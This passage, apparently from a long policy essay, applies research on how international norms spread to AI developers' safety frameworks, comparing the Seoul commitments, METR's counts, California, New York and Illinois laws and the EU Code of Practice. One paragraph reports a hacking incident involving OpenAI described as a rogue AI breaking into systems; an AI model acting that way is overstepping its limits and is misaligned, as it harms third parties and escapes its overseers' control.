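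The same treaty contained a much more exact norm. To join the common currency, countries had to meet numerical criteria, including a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of national income. A later pact added penalties for members that broke the limits. According to Van Kersbergen and Verbeek, smaller states that broke them were punished, while larger ones were not. Breaches were easy to see because the limits were numerical, but that didn't make anyone willing to punish a powerful member.

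### A number and an open-ended goal

If vagueness helps norms spread, a precise norm should spread less well than a vague one launched at the same time with the same backing. The 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing came close to providing this comparison. The 189 participating states endorsed two strategies for equality between women and men, which *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms* (Krook and True, 2012) traces through UN documents. One was gender-balanced decision-making, with a target of 30 percent women. The other was gender mainstreaming, the practice of considering how every public policy affects women and men. Mainstreaming has no numerical target, and it is hard to say what would count as a government's failure to do it.

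Quotas for female candidates and gender mainstreaming both spread. Few countries had such quotas or government offices for women before the 1990s, but more than a hundred later introduced these measures. Both norms disappointed their supporters. Most quota policies increased the number of women elected only slightly or not at all. Many mainstreaming programmes continued to deal only with women, and some governments used mainstreaming as a pretext for abolishing programmes aimed at women.

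The target did not keep countries from adopting quotas, which counts against a simple theory that vague norms spread more easily. But this isn't a clean test, because Krook and True's figure of more than a hundred covers quotas and government offices together, and a country could adopt a quota well below 30 percent. The two norms also differed in what they demanded, since quotas threaten the seats of sitting male politicians, while a mainstreaming office threatens few people.

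Krook and True claim that norms spread because they can carry different meanings. They treat norms as processes whose content keeps changing, because people argue about what a norm means and because the other norms around it change. A vague norm can become more specific and more demanding, as the norm of women's political participation did at the UN over fifty years. In the UN's early years, it meant the right to vote and to stand for office. By 1975 delegates were complaining that women still held few positions of leadership, and in 1995 they set the 30 percent target.

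States can also sign a precise text without accepting all of it, by entering reservations. The UN adopted a convention on women's political rights in 1952 with no votes against, but more than forty states reserved the right to ignore some of its provisions. The UN's later convention on discrimination against women is one of the most widely ratified human rights treaties, but according to Krook and True it also has the most reservations. A researcher who counted only signatures would greatly overstate how far these precise obligations had spread.

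### Does ambiguity keep a norm alive?

Wesley Widmaier and Luke Glanville defend vagueness on other grounds in *The Benefits of Norm Ambiguity* (2015). They studied the responsibility to protect, the idea that other countries should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. At a UN summit in 2005, states said they were prepared to act "on a case-by-case basis", without specifying how many deaths would require them to intervene. Widmaier and Glanville argue that such ambiguity lets leaders adapt a norm to unforeseen crises. States would probably have rejected a fixed trigger, since it might have committed them to a war they could not win. But ambiguity also lets leaders decide that a particular massacre does not qualify. The Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 but not in Syria.

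*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022), an essay on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, similarly argues that indeterminate norms can be resilient because people can renegotiate them without discarding them. Its example is the norm against impunity, which requires states and courts to seek justice for international crimes. When South Africa dealt with the crimes of apartheid, people thought amnesties could be part of seeking justice. The norm has survived even though people now mostly regard amnesties as the opposite of seeking justice.

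A norm that survives in this way may survive in name only. If people disagree about what counts as keeping it, we can learn little about their conduct from their continued endorsement. The anti-impunity norm did at least keep a recognisable core, since everyone agreed on which crimes it covered and that somebody had to pursue justice for them.

### How much a norm asks

None of this research directly measures how much a norm requires of its signatories. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this property depth of cooperation. A treaty is deep to the extent that it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper responds to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties and seldom face punishment, and who concluded that punishment matters little.

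Downs and colleagues thought this conclusion rested on a mistake about selection. In their example, a school board member who wants to cut spending on music attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier pieces, and play Haydn rather than Mahler. States also choose which treaties to sign, and if they sign only those that ask for little, they will have an excellent record of keeping them.

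To measure a treaty's depth, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on either the situation when states signed or the trend up to that point, though they admit both are crude. By this standard, several celebrated treaties look shallow. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side to increase its total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what they had been planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

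Downs and colleagues explain why depth should make enforcement necessary with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still by keeping its own high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other retaliates by suspending the treaty for a number of periods. The treaty holds only if

*g* ≤ *b*(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where *g* is the one-time gain from cheating, *b* is what each country gains from the treaty in every period that it lasts, *T* is the length of the retaliation, and δ is how much a country values the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Retaliation for two periods then deters cheating as long as *g* is no more than about 1.85 times *b*. Permanent retaliation raises the limit to 19 times.

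Deeper cuts increase both *g* and *b*, but *g* rises faster. In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of retaliation to sustain it. With permanent retaliation, the deepest sustainable cut is about 37 percent. The calculation does not depend on how clearly the treaty is worded, although in practice a country has to recognise cheating before it can retaliate.

The history of trade fits this fairly well. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also gave the new World Trade Organization stronger powers. Its rulings take effect unless every member rejects them, whereas under the old system either party to a dispute could veto a ruling.

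The Washington naval treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, is the most useful case for separating the effect of a norm's wording from the effect of how demanding it is. It limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed nearly 36,000. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. The treaty also barred new fortifications on certain islands without defining "fortification", and Japan broke that provision too. The vague wording gave Japan an excuse for the fortifications, but the tonnage limit was too clear to misread.

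The evidence is mixed. Treaties in the last years of the Cold War eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and cut other arsenals by about a third, with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such deep agreements exist, but reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but nobody can observe what it would have done, and the theory relies heavily on such counterfactuals. If critics can explain away a deep agreement by saying that the parties had stopped wanting the weapons, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

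### Combining the two properties

The table sorts some requirements on AI developers by both properties.

| | Undemanding | Demanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Publish a safety framework by February 2025. | Do not deploy or store a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon until its weights are secure against capable criminal groups. |
| **Vague** | Consider inviting outside evaluators, as appropriate. | Keep risk acceptable. |

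The cells on the left apply to a typical large developer, but the same words can have different depths for different signatories. The promise to publish required almost nothing new of Anthropic, which had published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, but it required more of a company that had never written such a document.

The norm "keep risk acceptable" may or may not be demanding. A regulator who thought a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe was too high might take it to forbid training most frontier models, while a developer might take it to forbid nothing it had planned. Somebody therefore has to interpret a vague norm before anyone can say how demanding it is.

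A specific norm can also become less demanding without becoming vaguer. If a developer raised the 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's weapons threshold to 90 percent, the threshold would be just as specific, but far fewer models would reach it.

The cost of a pause requirement is also uncertain when a developer accepts it, because the developer may never have to pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would cost a company $2 billion and the company sees a 5 percent chance of having to pause in the next two years. The expected cost is $100 million. If new models raise the chance to 60 percent, the expected cost rises to $1.2 billion under the same clause. A company can therefore sincerely accept a pause clause while its models are far from the threshold and regret it later. Publishing a framework, by contrast, costs about the same whatever the models can do.

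### Vague words, double meanings and open discretion

People use "vague" for at least three features of a text, and each gives a developer a different way to avoid the text's requirements. "Severe risk" is vague in the strict sense. Help with a pandemic weapon is clearly a severe risk and a wrong restaurant recommendation clearly isn't, but no sharp line separates the two. A developer accused of ignoring a severe risk can say that its case was borderline, though it can't say this about every case.

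Other terms have several meanings, each of which may be clear. "Pause" can mean that a developer stops training a model or only that it stops releasing it. Similarly, at Maastricht, a national minister and a regional one could each have given a precise but different definition of "subsidiarity". A developer accused of failing to pause can say that it kept the promise it thought it was making, and its critics may have honestly understood a different one.

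The Seoul signatories also explicitly gave themselves discretion. The text lets each company set its own thresholds and invite outside evaluators "as appropriate". A developer that uses this discretion does not break the clause and needs no excuse, even if critics think it chose badly.

Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion also have different remedies. A number or a list of examples can make a vague term more precise, and a definition can remove a double meaning. Neither removes discretion, because the developer still decides. Limiting discretion requires giving the decision to someone else, or at least making the developer justify its choice to people who can object, as national governments did to the Commission.

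### What each theory predicts

These theories make different predictions about a norm that requires developers to publish, test and pause. Publishing a framework by a set date is specific and fairly undemanding. Testing every new model before release is more demanding, and the requirement is specific about timing but vague about method. Pausing may be very demanding, and how specific that requirement is depends on the thresholds and on who judges the safeguards.

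If Franck is right that actors are more likely to comply with clear norms, developers will probably keep their promise to publish more reliably than their other promises, and evade their promise to pause mainly by exploiting its loose terms. It should also be harder for a developer with exact thresholds to continue past them than for one that wrote only about "unacceptable" risk.

Van Kersbergen and Verbeek's argument implies that promises to pause can spread widely as long as they leave the difficult questions open. A dispute over what the promises mean will probably begin when a model approaches a threshold. Krook and True's work also implies that nobody can know in advance whether the requirement will become stricter or weaker, because that depends on who takes part in the dispute and which other norms are gaining support.

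For Downs and colleagues, a norm's wording matters much less than how much it demands of developers. If they are right, publishing should spread easily, and so should any testing developers would have done anyway. Pause clauses should be rare or have thresholds that look distant. We should also expect developers to weaken or break these clauses as the thresholds get closer, unless the penalty for doing so rises too.

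Legro's findings suggest looking inside each company. Two developers with nearly identical pause clauses may behave differently if one sees staying at the frontier as essential to its mission and the other doesn't, much as the German and British navies treated the same submarine rules differently.

Comparing commitments to publish with commitments to pause helps test some of these predictions. If norms spread because they are vague, companies should have been more reluctant to promise a document by a fixed date than to make a loosely worded promise to halt. If norms spread because they demand little, companies should have been more reluctant to promise the halt, at least once they thought they might have to carry it out. Comparing exact pause clauses with loose ones would be a better test, since the two may be about equally demanding to honour. Developers that keep their loose clauses and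 drop their exact ones are probably avoiding precision. If they drop both kinds as their models approach the thresholds, the burden of pausing is the better explanation.

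## The requirement to publish a framework

Publishing is the easiest of the three requirements to check, because anyone can see whether a company has a framework on its website. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish theirs by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR counted frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these frameworks, covers the other eight. Six had published no framework: Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had each published a document that METR does not list as a framework.

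### Who published and who didn't

Sixty percent compliance is mediocre for a promise with a deadline. The figure also overstates the promise's effect, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their frameworks before they signed. Nine of the other seventeen companies produced new frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

The score looks better if some developers matter more than others. If the norm's purpose is to let outsiders see how the companies with the most capable models plan to handle those models, then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are critical to it, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and Inflection AI probably isn't. None of the companies METR lists as missing was a leading American developer.

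American signatories were also more likely to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven did, compared with three of the nine others (Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea). None of the three Chinese signatories did. American developers may feel more pressure because they share critics, customers and job applicants. Some companies that published nothing may also have thought their models were too far behind the leaders to count as frontier AI, an interpretation that the wording of the commitments arguably allows.

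METR's list has no framework from any company outside the twenty signatories. DeepSeek, for example, never signed and is not on the list. Wetterberg's research on clothing firms suggested that the best evidence of a norm is a firm that adopts it without being pressed to. The first three frameworks come closest to this because they were published before any pledge, although Anthropic was promoting the norm at the time. Every later framework in METR's count came from a company that had promised to write one. Before any law required publication, the practice had spread well among companies that made the promise, but there is little sign that it spread further.

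Missing the deadline had no formal consequence, since the signatories had agreed on none. METR writes that the six companies have "not yet" published, which implies that they still should. It also names them publicly, which is a kind of mild penalty.

The requirement also includes keeping the framework up to date, but METR lists an update for only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some of the others may have been too new to need one.

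### IBM, Samsung and the least that counts

IBM responded by summarising its existing AI governance practices. But the signatories had promised a framework focused on severe risks, and a general account of how a company governs AI can be accurate and useful without discussing what the company would do about a model that could help someone make a weapon. METR makes a similar objection, describing IBM as not having published "a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". IBM could argue that the Seoul commitments leave the form of the document to each signatory, and that a company with good practices has no need to invent new ones, but the promised focus on severe risks would still apply.

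Samsung's document has the right name, but it covers on-device AI. Models that run on a phone or a television have to be small, and frontier models are very large. Samsung might reply that it has no frontier models. If so, the promise may have required little of Samsung, but a document about other models still doesn't fulfil the promise.

A reasonable test of compliance is whether the document is public, covers the company's most capable general-purpose models, identifies at least one severe risk from them, and explains how the company will assess and limit that risk. IBM fails on severe risk, and Samsung fails on model coverage. Cohere passes narrowly because it covers malware, which can do severe damage. It also covers discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, but these are not the risks most signatories had in mind.

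The number of adopters depends heavily on what counts as a framework. If any document about AI safety or governance counts, fourteen of the twenty signatories (70 percent) complied. Twelve complied by METR's standard, and only nine (45 percent) did if a framework must contain capability thresholds.

In METR's comparison, all twelve frameworks share only three elements: safeguards on deployment, some arrangement for accountability, and a policy for updating the document. In practice, these are the minimum the norm requires. A company can include all three without stating what would make a model too dangerous.

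Published frameworks used to meet a higher minimum standard. The three frameworks in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, all had capability thresholds and conditions for halting. Of the nine developers that METR added later, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. This is what one would expect if a norm gains adopters by becoming looser, but the effect is modest, because the other six had them.

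### California makes the document compulsory

METR's December 2025 count is probably the last measurement of the voluntary norm unaffected by a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a large developer that has published a framework since then may have done so only because the law required it.

In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" using and publishing frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature later repeated this almost word for word. Lawmakers evidently thought that responsible companies already published frameworks, and wanted the rest to do the same. They also had a political reason to put it this way, since a bill looks more modest if it only requires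 what good companies already do.

The duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They have this duty whether or not they signed anything at Seoul. IBM and Samsung easily have the revenue, so the law covers them if they train a model that large. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, but it doesn't need a framework.

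A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models used only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains what kind of material it removed and why.

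The law also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework. If it doesn't, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. California has added the "or else" that the Seoul signatories left out, so in Crawford and Ostrom's terms, a promise is now a rule for as long as it remains in the framework.

But the law never requires a developer to withhold or stop a model. At most, it requires the developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". In the invented example of Heron, a criminal group could steal the model's weights. If the developer's framework forbids release until the weights are secure, releasing Heron before then breaks California law. But senior staff can release it as soon as they have weighed the risks if that is all the framework commits them to do.

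A developer can also avoid California's penalty for breaking an inconvenient clause, such as a pause clause, by deleting the clause first. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Anthropic's long explanation of February 2026 is also weaker evidence of a norm than it would have been a year earlier, because by February 2026 the company had a duty to justify changes. The explanation is still some evidence, since a much shorter statement would presumably have met that duty.

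The fine is small compared with what a developer could save by ignoring its pause clause. It is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. If a pause would cost a developer $2 billion, a $1 million fine would be 0.05 percent of that cost. A company that obeyed its pause clause because of this law would mostly be trying to avoid a lawsuit and bad publicity, unless a court found a very large number of violations.

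### New York and Illinois follow

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, is close to California's law, with the same ten headings and the same duty to comply. It is slightly stricter about the framework itself, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each matter. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

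The act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer that meets these conditions can keep operating a dangerous one.

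New York has assigned more people to check developers' compliance. Registration opened on 10 November 2026, ahead of the law's start on 1 January 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the office review companies' frameworks. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registrations should also give the state a list of who counts as a large frontier developer, a question nobody has had to settle for the voluntary norm.

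On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it was the first to require independent audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2028 and to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer or be paid according to the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, including with its own framework, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Illinois also bans operating without a disclosure statement, but an auditor who finds a model too dangerous has no power to stop it.

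### The bans on unsafe release that lawmakers dropped

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model under certain conditions. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer also could not have used such a model, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

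SB 1047 had several other provisions that SB 53 lacks. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly, including by halting its training, and had to describe when it would do so. The developer also had to state its safety requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether it had followed them. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly independent audit. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presented SB 53 as a transparency measure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 too before it passed.

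New York dropped a similar ban. The first RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, banned deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban first among the differences between the New York bill and SB 53. The amended act replaced the original article with a new one that omits the ban.

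OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, 張 writes, but declared their support a month after the governor signed it. They may have objected mainly to the ban, or they may have been accepting a law they could no longer prevent. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of the same four companies would not promise to automatically block the release of a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

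The dropped bans were demanding and vague, and they would have moved the final decision from the developer to the courts. Because "unreasonable risk" has no sharp boundary, companies could fairly complain that they couldn't predict how a court would interpret it. Any of these features could explain why the bans failed. But a preference for vague rules cannot explain the duties that survived, which set exact numbers such as 30 days to justify a change, 72 hours to report an incident, and $1 million for a violation. Lawmakers also dropped SB 1047's requirement that safety protocols be specific enough to check. The states therefore specified when a company must publish but didn't require it to be specific about what it will do.

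### The European Code goes further on stopping

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to adopting a framework, following it, and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

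The Code is stricter about thresholds than the American laws. For each major risk, signatories must define tiers of model capability. In the passage that METR quotes, these tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the developer therefore has to define another above it.

Signatories also commit to develop, internally use, or release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must deal with them before proceeding, and must withhold the model, restrict it, or withdraw it from the market if necessary. Before going ahead, the developer of Heron would have to conclude, using criteria it had already written down, that the chance of criminals stealing the weights was acceptable, rather than simply have senior staff weigh the risks.

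The developer still writes and applies those criteria itself, so a lenient company could accept a great deal of risk. But it has to justify its criteria to the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information, examine models and pursue recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

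Yet the Code requires less publicity than the American laws do. Under the Code, companies give the AI Office the full framework but publish only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company that METR lists as having published nothing, such as Mistral, could therefore satisfy the Code with a framework that only regulators have read. In Winston's terms, the American laws are mostly meant to remedy the public's ignorance, and the Code is meant to reduce the danger itself.

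| | What the public sees | Must the developer follow its framework? | Who enforces it | Duty to withhold or stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | Yes | Attorney General | None |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same | Yes | Attorney General and a dedicated state office | Only if the developer has no current disclosure statement |
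| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus the results of a yearly audit | Yes | State authorities, who also receive the audit report | Only if the developer has no current disclosure statement |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary | Yes, if it has signed | European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, if the risks are unacceptable by the developer's own criteria |

### Is a published framework worth much?

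Some critics think that requiring companies to publish promises they choose themselves is close to an empty formality. Under SB 53, a company that writes a weak framework and follows it has met its duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favours the first RAISE bill instead, because its duty to avoid releasing unreasonably dangerous models would give the public some recourse against a company that failed to protect them.

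In 2026, critics gained a concrete example when SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) counts the incident among the first hacks by a rogue AI. Wiener called the law's failure to cover it a mistake. The law's definitions make such gaps likely. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody, and the threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that breaks into another company's database and hurts nobody will usually fall below both thresholds.

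Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while regulating late may leave people exposed. On this view, SB 53 produces the evidence that later laws will need and lets officials verify what companies say about their risks. One co-author has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has moved to OpenAI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

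The short history of frameworks gives the defenders some support. METR could show that three of the twelve had no capability thresholds because the companies had published their frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, outsiders could compare the old text with the new one. A state can sue a company for ignoring its framework only if the company has one, and the auditors in Illinois will need one to audit against. These checks would be much harder without publication, though publication alone doesn't provide them.

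How much these laws can achieve depends on what the framework says. A sentence such as "we will not release a model that gives a novice a better than 10 percent chance of making a biological weapon" gives an auditor something to examine, while "We consider risks carefully before release" does not. Under SB 1047, a company could not have used the second sentence to state what it requires of itself. SB 53 permits both, and its fines give companies a reason to prefer the second, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken it. If companies' lawyers reason this way, frameworks will become vaguer as more states make them binding. From 2028, the audits in Illinois may discourage this, since a company whose framework is too vague to check will have to publish an auditor's report on it.

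## The requirement to test for dangerous capabilities

A developer could ask a new model a few dozen biology questions or spend months on laboratory trials, and either would count as testing. The precision of the requirement therefore depends on how clearly the frameworks describe what to look for and which results should worry the developer.

### What the frameworks share

The frameworks agree most on which dangers to look for. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report also found that the frameworks concentrate on a few dangers. Six frameworks cover AI that could automate AI research, but only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's list the manipulation of people.

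The frameworks agree less about how to test. Nine specify when or how often the developer will run its tests, typically during training, before release and afterwards; the exceptions are Cohere's, Nvidia's and xAI's. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities, which is missing from those three and from Magic's and Naver's. A company without that intention in its framework could test on schedule, find nothing because it prompted its model badly, and still have complied with its framework.

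Even a company that intends to test thoroughly can fall short. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Leaving out those techniques was more likely to hide a danger than the delay was, though the delay was easier to recognise as a breach. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. The old deadline was a little like one of Franck's idiot rules, since meeting it could have made the tests worse.

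The nine frameworks with capability thresholds define them differently. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions because they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. xAI kept some flexibility too, since its framework outlines quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize".

### Scoring the promises

METR recorded whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed source on how much the frameworks commit companies to. The paper, from the research organisation SaferAI, scores the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards,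 and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100 percent. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, for the version of its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33 percent, G42 scored 24, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. So the bar was very high, but most companies also scored well below what their competitors had shown to be possible.

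The weakest group was risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and which test results would show that it had exceeded that level. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22 percent on it, and even the imaginary company would have reached only 39 percent. Every company scored under 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. None committed to a process for finding unforeseen dangers, so the promised tests mostly cover dangers the companies had already listed.

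Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do from what it has published. Suppose tests show a model giving novices some help with a weapon. If the framework only rules out "severe" risk, a reader can't tell whether this result counts. In many cases, the reader also can't tell who would make the final decision or whether anyone could veto it. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could weaken whenever a rival's did.

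Stelling and colleagues gave discretionary wording lower marks than firm promises, so the low totals partly reflect their objection to vagueness and aren't independent evidence for it. The weights are also a matter of judgment. If we average only the two groups closest to testing, risk identification and risk analysis, OpenAI leads with 30 percent, Meta is second with 25, and Anthropic falls to third with 23.5. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

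The comparison with older industries is useful mainly as an ideal. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. An 18 percent score doesn't mean a company has dealt with 18 percent of its risk. A company also gets credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

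A company's conduct may also differ from its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's properties and test results, although it had committed to sharing its results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted those thresholds. This doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but it means xAI can't be accused of exceeding them under its current framework.

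### Do companies do what they promised?

The best evidence on how companies treat several promises made at the same time comes from an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. They included commitments to test models by attacking them (known as red teaming) and to protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what sixteen signatories had done by the end of 2024.

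They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For red teaming, they asked whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered the risks it had promised to test for. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Apple scored 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

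Companies did better on some commitments than others. For six of the eight, at least one company got full marks. But the average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it. One possible reason is that some of the scoring criteria are much harder to meet than others. A company can show that it "advances AI safety research" with a few papers, but to show that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, it must have set one up and be willing to talk about it.

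That willingness is the main problem with the result. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject, so a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The study is therefore good evidence that companies document some promises much more than others, but weaker evidence that they keep some more than others. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies with a zero, and all three had frameworks promising to secure model weights by the end of 2025.

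Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how the commitments were written. The commitments did not state what evidence would show that a company had met them, and nobody was responsible for checking. Most thresholds in safety frameworks have the same problems.

### Comparing thresholds across companies

To check a developer's judgment, an outsider needs to know what the developer's threshold means and which test would show whether a model has crossed it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimums that an auditor could check. Any company could still set a stricter limit.

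For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose to compare thresholds by expected harm, which for each kind of attack is

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm done by a success. To take invented numbers, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 2 percent, it adds another $50 million. Restricting who can use the model reduces this, so the same capability may be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable on a public website.

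In cybersecurity, the thresholds are only partly comparable. Google DeepMind's threshold and the lower of OpenAI's two describe roughly the same harm, but Google's depends on the extra damage a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold before Google's. OpenAI's upper threshold, which Astra later met, has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the threshold to be set later, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

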